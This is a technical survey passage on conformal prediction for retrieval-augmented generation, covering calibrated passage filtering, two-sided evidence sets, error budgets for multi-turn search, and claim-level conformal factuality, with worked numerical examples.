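# Conformal guarantees for factuality and abstention in retrieval-augmented generation

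## Retrieval-augmented generation and the conformal guarantee

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages from a document collection, and a language model answers a question with those passages in its prompt. Companies use RAG to build assistants that draw on their own manuals, case files or clinical guidelines. RAG makes many answers more accurate, but some still contain statements that no passage supports.

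Conformal prediction is a statistical method that limits how often such failures happen. It uses a sample of past queries with checked answers to compute a cut-off on some score. On new queries of the same kind, the failure rate then stays, on average, at or below a level the operator picked beforehand, say 10%. In a RAG system, the cut-off can determine which passages reach the model, which statements stay in the answer, or whether the user gets an answer.

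### One query, from search to answer

HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need several facts from Wikipedia, includes one about the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier. The only clue to his identity is his title, which marked him as a eunuch. The benchmark's answer is "Serb".

Before any question arrives, the operator of a RAG system cuts the documents into short passages and runs each one through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The retriever does the same to the question and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, often five or ten of them. The language model, or generator, receives the question with these passages and writes an answer. Many of the systems in the conformal literature then split the answer into claims, which are short statements that a checker can judge one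 at a time, such as that a certain vizier held the title or that he was a Serb, and score each claim by how well the passages support it.

In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) asked three models the vizier question under three conditions: told to use only the passages, allowed to combine the passages with what they had learned in training, and given no passages. GPT-4o mini answered correctly only without the passages. It wrongly answered "Bosnian" when allowed to combine the two sources, and declined to answer when told to use only the passages. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "Bosnian" under all three conditions.

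### Missing, misleading and unused evidence

An error like this can enter at several points, and the wrong answer may look the same in each case. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three tests for locating the source: giving the model a verified passage, replacing that passage with a plausible false one, and moving the passage elsewhere in the same prompt. If the verified passage corrects the answer, the error came from retrieval. If the answer changes when only the passage's position changes, the generator uses information differently depending on where it appears in the prompt.

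Evidence can be missing because the retriever cannot find it or because the system never searches for it. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) separates these causes on MuSiQue, another benchmark of multi-step questions, by adding a running list of unresolved sub-questions without changing the retriever or the documents. Missing-evidence failures fell from 382 to 234 with one retriever and from 383 to 274 with another, so many of these failures came from what the system searched for. However, the system also more often marked a sub-question as resolved too early or gave no answer.

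Retrieved evidence can also be bad. Similarity search finds text on the right subject, but that text may lack the fact needed. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella et al., 2026) treats the risk that such text misleads the generator as a basic problem of the technique. Retrieved documents may also contradict each other. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems that plan their own searches, cites hallucination rates of up to 33% in commercial legal research tools that use retrieval.

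The generator may also leave good evidence unused. To measure how often this happens, Elchafei and colleagues broke 1,500 medical questions into 11,007 sub-questions and sorted each by how the answers changed between the three modes. Over all models, they classed the evidence as missing for 7.0% of sub-questions, as misaligned with the answer for 7.5%, and as overridden by the model's prior knowledge for 28.4%. On HotpotQA, the overridden share was 42.3%. They conclude that hallucination in RAG comes more from generation than from retrieval. That may be right, but the numbers are less reliable than they look, because the "missing" share doesn't measure retrieval alone. All three models used the same retriever, yet that share was 20.6% for Gemini and 0.2% for GPT-4o mini. The sorting depends partly on whether a model declines to answer, and some models decline more readily than others.

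Newer models still make unsupported claims, even with retrieval. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with retrieval on 60 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Only 65.33% of its answers had every claim supported. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, reached 64.83%, but each model checked its own claims, so the similar scores are weak evidence about which is better.

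A figure like 65% measures current performance but gives the operator no way to change it. Retrieval scores alone do not help either, because a similarity of 0.8 between question and passage is not a probability of 80%. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that evaluation scores alone do not provide a calibrated rule for deciding which claims to keep at a stated level of reliability. Conformal prediction is a way to build such a rule.

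### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, uses separate data to build a system and to calibrate it. Let α be the error level, the probability of failure that the operator will tolerate, so that 1−α is the target level. The procedure has four steps.

1. Fix the system and a score function s(x, y), which gives a number to a query x paired with a possible outcome y. In this section a high score means a bad fit.
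2. Take n labelled cases that played no part in building the system (the calibration set) and compute the score of each, Sᵢ = s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ), with the correct outcome as Yᵢ.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The threshold τ is the k-th smallest, which statisticians call the k-th order statistic, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. If k comes out larger than n, set τ to infinity.
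4. For a new query x, return every outcome y with s(x, y) ≤ τ.

The promise is that the returned set contains the correct outcome with probability at least 1−α. This probability is the coverage.

A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a RAG system answers questions about national descent by giving a probability to each nationality on a list. A natural score, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use for image labels, is one minus the probability that the system gave to the correct answer. The operator has n = 19 checked questions and wants α = 0.10. The sorted scores are:

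0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.24, 0.29, 0.33, 0.38, 0.46, 0.57, 0.71, 0.93

Here (n+1)(1−α) = 20 × 0.90 = 18, so k = 18 and τ = 0.71. The system therefore returns every nationality with a probability of at least 0.29. If it assigns the vizier probabilities of 0.48 for Bosnian, 0.31 for Serb, 0.12 for Greek and 0.09 for Albanian, it returns the set {Bosnian, Serb}.

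The 90% coverage follows from ranking the new case's score, computed with its correct answer, among the 19 old scores. If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The set includes the correct answer unless that score is above the 18th-lowest old score, which rules out the top two places. The remaining 18 of the 20 places give a probability of 90%.

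The general proof is the same argument with letters. Assume that no two scores are equal. The new score Sₙ₊₁ is at most τ exactly when no more than k−1 calibration scores lie below it, in other words when its rank among all n+1 scores is k or lower. Each rank has probability 1/(n+1), so

P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ τ) = k/(n+1).

Since k is at least (n+1)(1−α), the coverage is at least 1−α. Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so the coverage is at most 1−α + 1/(n+1). With α = 0.10, the coverage is between 90% and 95% for 19 cases, and between 90% and 90.1% for 999 cases.

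Only the upper bound on coverage requires the scores to be distinct. If some are equal, we can break the ties at random and use the same argument. The new score is then at most τ whenever its rank is k or lower, and possibly in other cases, so ties can only raise coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that coverage exceeds the upper bound by at most the probability that the new score ties with an old one. This matters in practice because a language model that rates its own confidence in steps of ten will often produce ties. Adding a little random noise to the scores removes the ties.

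The n+1 in the formula matters when there are few calibration cases. With 20 cases and a 90% target, taking the 18th smallest score, because 18 is 90% of 20, would give a coverage of only 18/21, or 85.7%. The formula gives k = 19 and a coverage of 90.5%. With 8 cases and α = 0.10, k would be 9, so the threshold is infinite and the system returns every possible answer, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless. A finite threshold requires at least 9 cases for a 90% target and at least 19 for a 95% target. Rehman and Yeh calibrate on 30, so at their 95% target k is 30, and the single worst calibration case sets the threshold.

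The proof does not depend on the quality of the model or the score, but the usefulness of the output depends on the choice of score. Scores that were random noise would still give valid coverage, but the sets would contain a random selection of most of the possible answers.

### What has to be exchangeable

The proof depends on every rank being equally likely. This holds if the n+1 cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though the latter are not independent.

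In a RAG system, a case consists of the query and everything the fixed pipeline does with it. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, write each calibration case as a tuple of prompt, response, claims and annotations. The tuples must be exchangeable, but the elements within a tuple may depend on each other in any way. In Rehman and Yeh's system, for example, the model can retrieve up to three times per question, and what it searches for next, if anything, depends on what it has already found. This does not invalidate the guarantee, provided that the same policy runs on calibration and live queries.

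Claims from one answer therefore do not count as separate cases, so thirty answers with ten claims each make a calibration set of 30.

The operator must also choose the score before looking at the calibration set. If someone tries two scoring models on the calibration data and keeps the one with fewer errors, the results will look better on that data than on new queries. Angelopoulos and colleagues use nearly this example to show how the guarantee can fail. The same problem arises when someone tunes prompts, chunk sizes or retrieval settings on the calibration queries. Tuning on one set of queries and calibrating on another avoids it.

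The guarantee also depends on where the calibration queries come from. Rehman and Yeh kept only questions that met their rules on answers and on extractable Wikipedia evidence, and they say that these rules define the population they evaluated. The guarantee for a threshold calibrated on such a sample does not extend to a live query whose subject has no Wikipedia article. They also divided the same 60 questions at random into calibration and test halves 100 times, which makes the two halves exchangeable by construction. Such experiments are common, and they check that the method works when exchangeability holds, but not whether it holds for a system in use.

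### What the guarantee leaves open

The 90% is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new query. Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. With a particular calibration set, the long-run rate will be somewhat above or below 90%, and by more when n is small.

The guarantee also averages over kinds of query. Suppose that nine queries in ten concern well-known subjects and the rest concern obscure ones, and that the system covers 95% of the first group but only 45% of the second. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, so a 90% guarantee holds, but the system fails 55% of the time for a user who asks only about obscure subjects. Cherian and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice, with lower correctness for subjects that are probably rare in the model's training text.

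Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a useful guarantee for each individual query is impossible without further assumptions. When queries vary continuously, any method that guaranteed 1−α coverage at every query, whatever the distribution of the data, would have to include each possible answer, even an absurd one, with probability at least 1−α.

Finally, the guarantee applies only to the system that produced the calibration scores. After a change in the model version, the document index or the mix of users, new scores can no longer be assumed to rank among the calibration scores as they did before, and the threshold does not reveal the problem. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that conformal filtering is fragile when the distribution shifts or when distracting material appears.

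### From sets of labels to sets of answers

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999. Vovk had studied under Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow, and according to Angelopoulos and Bates, the idea of scoring how unusual a case is grew out of Kolmogorov's theory of random sequences. Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced the split version in 2002. Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and colleagues later made the method popular among statisticians in the United States. The method usually produced a set of labels or an interval of numbers.

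Language models do not fit this mould, because nobody can score every possible text. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrated the sampling of answers instead. Their procedure draws answers from the model one by one. It discards an answer that is too similar to one already in the set or that has too low an estimated quality, and it stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 draws. That makes three thresholds to set together, λ = (λ₁, λ₂, λ₃), and the aim is

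P( P(the set contains an acceptable answer | calibration data) ≥ 1−ε ) ≥ 1−δ.

Here ε is the tolerated failure rate and δ, which the experiments fix at 5%, is the tolerated chance of drawing a misleading calibration set. This guarantee is stricter than the marginal one. To meet it, Quach and colleagues count the calibration failures under each candidate setting of λ and compute the probability of seeing so few if the true failure rate were ε. With 100 cases and ε = 0.10, 4 or fewer failures would occur by luck about 2% of the time. They keep the settings that pass this test after a correction for the number tried, then pick one that gives small sets with few wasted draws. If no setting passes, the method abstains.

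In tests on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA questions, the method's average failure rates stayed within the target. On TriviaQA, averaged over error levels, stopping rules that used the model's likelihoods gave sets less than half as large as a rule that only counted draws. The method has a limit that ordinary conformal prediction does not. A classifier can always return every label, but if a model produces no acceptable answer in 20 draws for a third of the queries, no threshold can lower the failure rate to 10%.

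The larger difficulty is using the resulting set. A reader who receives {Bosnian, Serb} knows that the set probably contains the right answer but can't tell which one it is, and five X-ray reports that disagree about the lungs are harder still to use. Quach and colleagues concede that large sets can be "unwieldy to use". Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, call sets of this kind "difficult to interpret and act upon", and Cherian and colleagues do not consider them practical for language models at all. Mohri and Hashimoto instead return one answer and delete its doubtful claims. In RAG, a cut-off can also be applied before the model writes anything. A method called Conflare calibrates how similar a passage must be to the query before the generator receives it.

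## Calibrating which passages to keep

If a RAG system keeps a fixed number of passages, or every passage above a similarity cut-off chosen by trial and error, the operator does not know how often it leaves out the passage with the answer. *CONFLARE* (Rouzrokh, Faghani et al., 2024) instead sets the cut-off by conformal prediction so that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, the passages above it include one that answers the question.

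### A cut-off from questions with known answers

The calibration set consists of n queries for which someone has marked the passages that contain the answer, known as gold passages. For each query xᵢ with gold passages Gᵢ, the operator records the highest similarity that any of them reaches:

Sᵢ = max s(xᵢ, p), taken over the passages p in Gᵢ.

Unlike in the last section, a high score here is good, so the threshold τ comes from the low end of the sorted scores. It is the j-th smallest score, where j = ⌊(n+1)α⌋ and the brackets mean rounding down. For a new query x, the system keeps every passage p with s(x, p) ≥ τ, or all passages if j is 0.

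With 19 calibration queries and α = 0.10, j = 2. If the three lowest scores are 0.41, 0.52 and 0.55, then τ = 0.52. The new query loses all its gold passages only if its best gold score is one of the two lowest of the 20, which has a probability of 10%. The number of passages kept varies by query, from perhaps two for a narrow question to forty for a vague one.

Rouzrokh and colleagues turn this into a step-by-step procedure. For each calibration question, they rank passages by similarity and use the similarity of the first one that answers the question as the score. A language model can write the questions from a sample of the documents and judge which passages answer them. They provide a software package but report no test of whether coverage reaches the target. Their percentile formula omits the n+1 correction, but this makes little difference with the several hundred questions they suggest.

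The synthetic questions are a bigger worry. A model that writes a question from a passage will probably reuse some of its words, which makes the two look more similar than a real user's question and its answer. The threshold is then too high and excludes the gold passages for live queries more often than α allows. Rouzrokh and colleagues call the method's reliability questionable when the generated questions differ much from real ones. A weak embedding model does less harm to the guarantee. It lowers the threshold, which lengthens the prompt, and the prompt may no longer fit the generator's context window.

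### One gold passage, all of them, or most

Keeping at least one gold passage is enough only when a single passage can answer the question, which is not the case for multi-step questions like those in HotpotQA. To keep all the gold passages with probability 1−α, the operator records the lowest gold similarity for each calibration query instead of the highest, and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. This lowers the threshold.

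*Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cuts the retrieved documents into snippets of about 500 characters and calibrates on the pooled scores of all relevant snippets from all calibration queries. Its 1−α is therefore the probability that a relevant snippet survives the filter, which can differ a lot from the probability that a query keeps its evidence. Suppose that ten queries have 18 relevant snippets each and twenty queries have one each. A filter that keeps all 180 snippets from the first ten queries and drops the other 20 retains 90% of the relevant snippets, but two thirds of the queries lose their only evidence. Snippets from one query, like claims from one answer, are also not sampled separately, so a random sample of queries does not by itself justify the guarantee.

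Chakraborty and colleagues tested the filter on two retrieval collections, NeuCLIR and RAGTIME, with separate topics for calibration and testing. Llama 3.3 70B labelled the snippets as relevant or not, with a manual check of a tenth of them. Coverage met or slightly exceeded the target at every error level from 0.05 to 0.40. On NeuCLIR, a cut-off on embedding similarity removed 22% of the context at α = 0.05, 35% at 0.10 and 53% at 0.20. ARGUE F1, which compares an answer with facts that human assessors listed, stayed close to the unfiltered score of 0.69, at 0.72, 0.70 and 0.68 respectively. With GPT-4o's ratings in place of embedding similarity, the filter removed 58% at α = 0.10 with the same F1 of 0.70. However, GPT-4o's ratings fall on a few round values, so the amount removed changes only in jumps.

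For comparison, keeping the 30 best snippets per query removed 30% of the context but retained only 76% of the relevant snippets. A fixed cosine similarity cut-off of 0.50 removed 35% and also retained 76%, on average over queries. The calibrated cut-off removed the same 35% but retained about 90% of the relevant snippets. This is odd because a calibrated cut-off is also fixed once set, and two cut-offs that remove the same share of snippets by the same score should keep the same ones. Chakraborty and colleagues do not explain the difference. It may come from averaging over queries, which gives more weight to queries with few relevant snippets than a count of snippets does. If so, their filter also retains a smaller share of the relevant snippets for those queries than its 90% suggests.

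### Evidence outside the retrieved pool

*CONFLARE* compares the query with every passage in the collection, so a low enough cut-off always retrieves a gold passage if the collection contains one. Many systems instead fetch the top K passages and filter only those, so they can calibrate only on the gold passages that are in the top K.

Geissler and colleagues studied this problem with a two-stage method. A conformal filter first removes passages with low retrieval scores. After the generator answers, a small classifier uses the generator's attention to each passage to estimate whether the answer is consistent with the evidence. They tested the method on Natural Questions and the 12 datasets of RAGBench, with α = 0.10 and K = 10. They retrieved passages with BM25, which matches words rather than embeddings. They counted a passage as correct if it came from the right source document and, for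 Natural Questions, also resembled the reference answer.

To check whether a retriever suits a dataset, Geissler and colleagues measure the share of questions for which at least one passage clears the cut-off. If every question had a correct passage among its ten, this share should be about 90% or higher. It was 91.1% on Natural Questions, but only 75.8% on FinQA and 61.4% on TAT-QA, which both contain financial questions. On these two datasets, BM25 often failed to place the correct passage in the top ten, so the test questions did not resemble the cases used to set the cut-off. Reranking the results with a second model removed incorrect passages from the top ten and pushed the share on Natural Questions well above 90%, which they consider too optimistic. They warn that exchangeability depends on the combination of retriever, dataset and K, and that designers cannot assume it.

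The filter's effect on answers followed the same pattern. On ExpertQA, where 93.7% of questions kept a passage, filtering raised the rate of consistent answers from 53.0% to 59.5%. It lowered the rate from 59.7% to 49.5% on FinQA and from 65.3% to 49.7% on TAT-QA. A low share of questions keeping a passage is therefore a useful warning, but a high share is weaker evidence because the measure counts any passage above the cut-off, relevant or not. The attention classifier has no conformal guarantee, and at best it ranked a consistent answer above an inconsistent one 77% of the time.

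Geissler and colleagues also state the guarantee backwards. They write that a passage above the cut-off is correct with probability 1−α, but the method controls the probability that a correct passage lands above the cut-off. These probabilities can differ greatly. If 2 of 10 passages are correct, and the filter keeps 90% of the correct ones and half of the others, it keeps on average 1.8 correct passages and 4 incorrect ones, so fewer than a third of the kept passages are correct.

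The effect of a limited pool is easy to calculate. Let h be the hit rate, the share of queries with a gold passage in the top K. Calibration on those queries gives

h(1−α) ≤ P(the kept set includes a gold passage) ≤ h.

In *TRAQ*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2023) tuned a retriever for the biomedical benchmark BioASQ, and its top 20 results included the gold passage for 75.7% of the test questions. With α = 0.10, the kept set is guaranteed to include the gold passage for 68.1% of all questions, and no threshold could raise that above 75.7%. An operator who calibrates only on questions where the retriever found the gold passage will not see this. One remedy is to keep the misses in the calibration set with a score of minus infinity. If more than a share α of the queries are misses, as would be the case here, the threshold also becomes minus infinity, and the operator can tell that the retriever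 needs improvement or a larger K.

### Separate sets for support and refutation

Retrieved passages may also contradict each other, so Jenkins and Cardei (2026) calibrate two cut-offs in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their method starts from a claim rather than a query and returns one set of passages that may support the claim and another set that may refute it.

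The scores come from a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text entails or contradicts another. For each claim c and passage r, it gives a probability of support, p⁺(c, r), and a probability of contradiction, p⁻(c, r). The support threshold τ⁺ comes from calibration claims that have at least one labelled supporting passage. Each such claim contributes the highest p⁺ among its supporting passages, and τ⁺ is the low quantile of these scores, as before. The refutation threshold τ⁻ comes in the same way from claims with labelled refuting passages. For a new claim, the two sets are

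E⁺(c) = {r : p⁺(c, r) ≥ τ⁺} and E⁻(c) = {r : p⁻(c, r) ≥ τ⁻}.

If the pool holds a supporting passage, E⁺ includes at least one such passage with probability at least 1−α. E⁻ has the same guarantee for refuting passages. For a claim with both kinds of evidence, each set fails with probability at most α, so by the union bound both succeed with probability at least 1−2α. An operator who wants a joint guarantee of 90% sets α = 0.05 for each set.

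Jenkins and Cardei tested this on VitaminC, a benchmark that pairs claims with different revisions of the same Wikipedia paragraph. One claim is that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on 10 February 2020. One revision gives 40,625 and another 40,627, and the method puts them in opposite sets. Each claim's candidate pool held its labelled passages and six unrelated ones. They calibrated on 2,000 claims and tested on another 2,000, of which 1,196 had evidence on both sides.

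| Error level per side | Support coverage | Refutation coverage | Both sides covered (bound) | Passages in support set | Share of these that support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.966 | 0.960 | 0.921 (0.90) | 4.87 | 33.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.921 | 0.929 | 0.843 (0.80) | 3.26 | 44.5% |
| 0.20 | 0.830 | 0.854 | 0.694 (0.60) | 2.03 | 56.6% |

The joint rates are close to the product of the two separate rates, as they would be if failures on the two sides were independent. The 1−2α bound is therefore only slightly conservative when α is small.

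At α = 0.10, a passage enters the support set if the NLI model gives it a support probability of only 8.2%, and fewer than half of the passages in the set support the claim, so they still need checking. The set contained all of a claim's supporting passages only 45.7% of the time. Calibrating the sets to include every supporting passage raised that to 91.6%, but the average set grew from 3.26 to 8.31 passages. Jenkins and Cardei recommend the smaller sets for a reviewer who needs one good passage, and the larger ones for audits and citations. Neither version handles claims that can only be established by combining passages, because the NLI model scores each passage alone.

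Calibration did about as well as a well-chosen fixed cut-off. When Jenkins and Cardei tried many cut-offs directly on the test data, a support probability of 0.10 gave coverage of about 91% with 3.07 passages, much the same as the calibrated version. Calibration is useful because it finds such a cut-off without using the test data. A cut-off of 0.7, which would have been a plausible guess, covered only 75.2% of claims.

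With a weaker NLI model, the support sets doubled to 6.71 passages, while coverage fell only to 0.877. Over five draws, coverage averaged 0.873, slightly below the target. The calibration claims came from the benchmark's training split and the test claims from its validation split, so a small difference between the splits may explain the shortfall. The shortfall was larger on FEVER, another fact-checking benchmark.

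The method also gives a verdict. If only one set contains passages, it returns that side. If both do, it returns the side with the higher top probability, and if neither does, it abstains. No guarantee applies to this verdict, and VitaminC is a poor test of its accuracy because 803 of the 804 test claims with a single correct verdict were supported. A program that always answered "supported" would score 99.9% on those claims.

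Jenkins and Cardei ran a small live pilot without a prepared pool. They rephrased 60 VitaminC claims as questions, retrieved eight passages for each from a corpus of 15,000, and had a 7-billion-parameter model answer. Retrieval found no supporting passage for 176 of the 194 claims in the answers, partly because 170 of the 194 were remarks about missing context, which a passage could hardly support. For the other 18 claims, the pool contained supporting evidence, and the support set included it in 17 cases. This is consistent with the guarantee, but the sample is very small.

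The verdicts were much worse. The method labelled as supported 54.5% of the claims that had no supporting evidence. It did not abstain on any of the 142 claims for which the pool held neither support nor refutation. The low cut-off of 8.2% probably contributed, since some passage will nearly always clear it. The threshold only reflects how low a real supporting passage tends to score. It cannot supply evidence that the retriever missed, and it does not stop irrelevant passages from being kept instead.

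### Adding a guarantee for the answer

Even when the right passage reaches the generator, the model may misuse or ignore it. In the tests in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the system could search up to three times and collect up to ten documents each time. Even with this much retrieval, only 55.6% to 76.0% of its unfiltered answers had every claim supported, though some of the failures came from missing evidence.

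Li and colleagues address this with TRAQ, a three-step method that calibrates the retriever and the generator separately and adds the two error levels.

1. Calibrate a similarity cut-off at error level α_R, so that the kept passages include the gold passage with probability at least 1−α_R.
2. Give the generator each calibration question with its gold passage and sample 30 answers. Group answers with the same meaning, and score each group by its share of the 30. Calibrate a cut-off on this share at error level α_G, so that the groups above it include a correct answer with probability at least 1−α_G.
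3. For a new question, build such a set of answers for every kept passage and return all the sets combined.

The combined set can lack a correct answer only if the gold passage is not kept or the answer set built from it has no correct answer, because other passages can only add answers. The probability of failure is therefore at most α_R + α_G.

Suppose α_R = 0.04 and α_G = 0.06. Out of 1,000 questions, we expect the system to lose the gold passage for at most 40, and to miss the correct answer despite having the gold passage for at most 60. In the worst case these are all different questions, so at most 100 fail and the combined set succeeds for at least 90%. If the failures were independent, the guaranteed success rate would be 0.96 × 0.94 = 90.24%, which is only 0.24 percentage points higher than the rate from adding the two error levels.

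The operator can divide the total between α_R and α_G in any way, as long as the choice does not use the calibration data. A larger α_R gives fewer passages, and a larger α_G gives fewer answers per passage. Li and colleagues search for the best split on a separate set of questions, which made the final sets 16.2% smaller on average at the 80% and 90% targets. With GPT-3.5 and a 90% target, the sets still averaged 10.3 different answers per question on Natural Questions and 5.9 on TriviaQA. With Llama 2 7B, the average on TriviaQA was 118.

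Measured coverage was usually above the target, partly because the generator sometimes gave the right answer from an irrelevant passage. But the tests were generous. Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its words overlapped moderately with the reference, and they used only questions for which the gold passage was among the top 20 and at least one of the 30 sampled answers was correct. The proof requires both conditions, and with the BioASQ retriever described above, the passage condition alone excludes about a quarter of the questions. For questions that the generator cannot answer, Li and colleagues propose adding "I do not know" to the set when a separate classifier predicts failure.

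### Bounding the average loss of a whole system

*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) computes an upper limit on the average loss of a complete RAG configuration rather than calibrating a passage cut-off. The loss is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad the output is. A configuration fixes how many items the system retrieves, how many outputs it generates and how different those outputs must be.

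Let R̂ be the average loss on N calibration queries and δ the tolerated chance of a misleading calibration sample. One of their two formulas for the limit b is the solution above R̂ of

R̂ ln(R̂/b) + (1−R̂) ln((1−R̂)/(1−b)) = ln(1/δ)/N.

The other uses the binomial distribution, and they take the lower of the two limits. With R̂ = 0.30, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.10, b is about 0.33, so an operator can say with 90% confidence that the average loss on similar queries is below that. The calculation can also start from a maximum acceptable loss and return the configurations that pass the kind of test Quach and colleagues use for their sampling settings.

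The experiments used Llama 2 7B on four datasets of text-generation tasks, such as writing email subject lines. The loss was 1 minus ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference text's wording appears in the output in the same order. The limits held on random test samples and were often close to the measured losses. For all four retrievers tested, the limits fell as the system retrieved more items. Kang and colleagues also prove that retrieval lowers the limit with high probability, but only for a one-layer model that reads each example as a single token.

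This kind of limit is useful for choosing between configurations. It accounts for retrieval failures automatically, since a missing passage makes the output worse. However, it doesn't show whether the evidence for a particular answer was retrieved, and a false answer can still have a very low ROUGE-L loss if it differs from the reference only in one date.

### An error budget for several searches

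Systems that search repeatedly must also decide when to stop. In *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose MiCP, which calibrates the passage filter, the decision to stop and the final set of answers.

When several searches retrieve the same gold passage, the passage filter uses its best score. The threshold keeps at least 90% of the gold passages that the system retrieved in any search. This is a guarantee per passage, like the one for snippets above, and it doesn't cover gold passages that no search found.

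After each search, the model samples 15 answers. If they agree closely enough, the system stops and returns the set of answers that have been frequent so far. If it reaches the last turn, it also adds "Can't Answer" to the set. The set counts as a success if it contains the correct answer, or if it contains "Can't Answer" and the model never sampled the correct answer. The system should avoid stopping before the correct answer has appeared, because the set would then contain neither the correct answer nor "Can't Answer".

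MiCP gives each turn t its own error level αₜ. At that turn, the stopping threshold lets through at most a share αₜ of the questions for which no correct answer has appeared yet. The levels must satisfy

Σₜ (1−cₜ) αₜ ≤ (1−c) α.

Here cₜ is the share of questions still in progress at turn t that the model can answer at that turn, and c is the share for which a correct answer appears at any turn. The right-hand side is the part of the total error allowed for stopping too early. The rest, cα, covers correct answers that the model sampled too rarely to enter the final set.

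For example, let α = 0.10 and c = 0.60, so the budget for stopping is 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.040. Over three turns with cₜ of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50, the levels 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 use the whole budget (0.014 + 0.011 + 0.015 = 0.040). Easy questions may justify a higher level at the first turn, and harder ones a higher level later. Zhou and colleagues search for a good split of the budget on 300 separate questions. The shares cₜ and c come from the calibration sample, so the inequality holds only approximately for new questions.

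Across five question-answering datasets and three models, MiCP met or exceeded its coverage target in nearly all cases, but it mostly saved few turns. GPT-4o mini averaged 2.50 of a maximum three turns on HotpotQA and used all three on Natural Questions. The largest saving was on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions follow templates, where Qwen3.5-9B averaged 1.78 turns. The answer sets also remained large. Averaged over the error levels tested, Qwen3.5-9B returned 10.75 answers per question on HotpotQA and 43.25 on MuSiQue.

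## Removing unsupported claims from an answer

A model may get one sentence of an answer wrong even when its prompt contains the right passages. Discarding the whole answer would waste the correct parts. Conformal factuality, a method by Mohri and Hashimoto, instead deletes individual claims, using a threshold set so that the remaining answer has no errors for a chosen share of queries, such as 90%.

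### From labelled claims to a threshold

The calibration set consists of n queries and the system's answers. Someone has marked every claim in those answers as supported or unsupported. The procedure has five steps.

1. Split each answer into claims, usually with a language model.
2. Give each claim c a score s(c), such as how often the claim reappears when the model answers the same question again.
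3. For each calibration query i, record the highest score of any unsupported claim, Sᵢ = max s(c). If the answer has no unsupported claims, Sᵢ is minus infinity.
4. Sort these n values. The threshold τ is the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, or infinity if k is larger than n.
5. For a new query, keep only the claims with s(c) > τ and have a language model merge them into readable text.

Sᵢ is the lowest threshold that removes every unsupported claim from answer i. Setting the threshold to the k-th smallest Sᵢ therefore removes all unsupported claims from at least k of the n calibration answers. By the ranking argument, it does the same for a new answer with probability at least 1−α.

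For an invented example, suppose a boiler manufacturer runs a RAG assistant on its manuals and has labelled the answers to 19 queries. Six answers have no unsupported claims. The values of Sᵢ, in order, are

−∞ (six times), 0.18, 0.24, 0.29, 0.35, 0.41, 0.46, 0.50, 0.55, 0.59, 0.63, 0.67, 0.71, 0.86.

With α = 0.10, k is 18 and τ is 0.71. A customer then asks about a low-pressure warning, and the assistant's answer contains five claims:

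| Claim | Score | Supported by the manual | Kept at τ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning appears below 0.8 bar | 0.93 | Yes | Yes |
| Opening the filling valve raises the pressure | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
| The valve should be closed at 1.5 bar | 0.74 | Yes | Yes |
| The warning clears within a minute | 0.66 | No | No |
| The yearly service includes a pressure check | 0.52 | Yes | No |

The filter removes the unsupported claim, but also a supported one that scored lower. At α = 0.20, k is 16 and τ is 0.63, so the unsupported claim stays and this answer is one of the failures the operator has agreed to tolerate. At α = 0.05, τ rises to 0.86. Both remaining claims are then correct, but the customer learns to open the valve and not when to close it.

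### Why deleting claims gives coverage

This procedure returns a shorter answer instead of a set. Mohri and Hashimoto connect it to coverage by assigning to each answer y the set of all statements that entail it:

E(y) = {y′ : y′ ⇒ y}.

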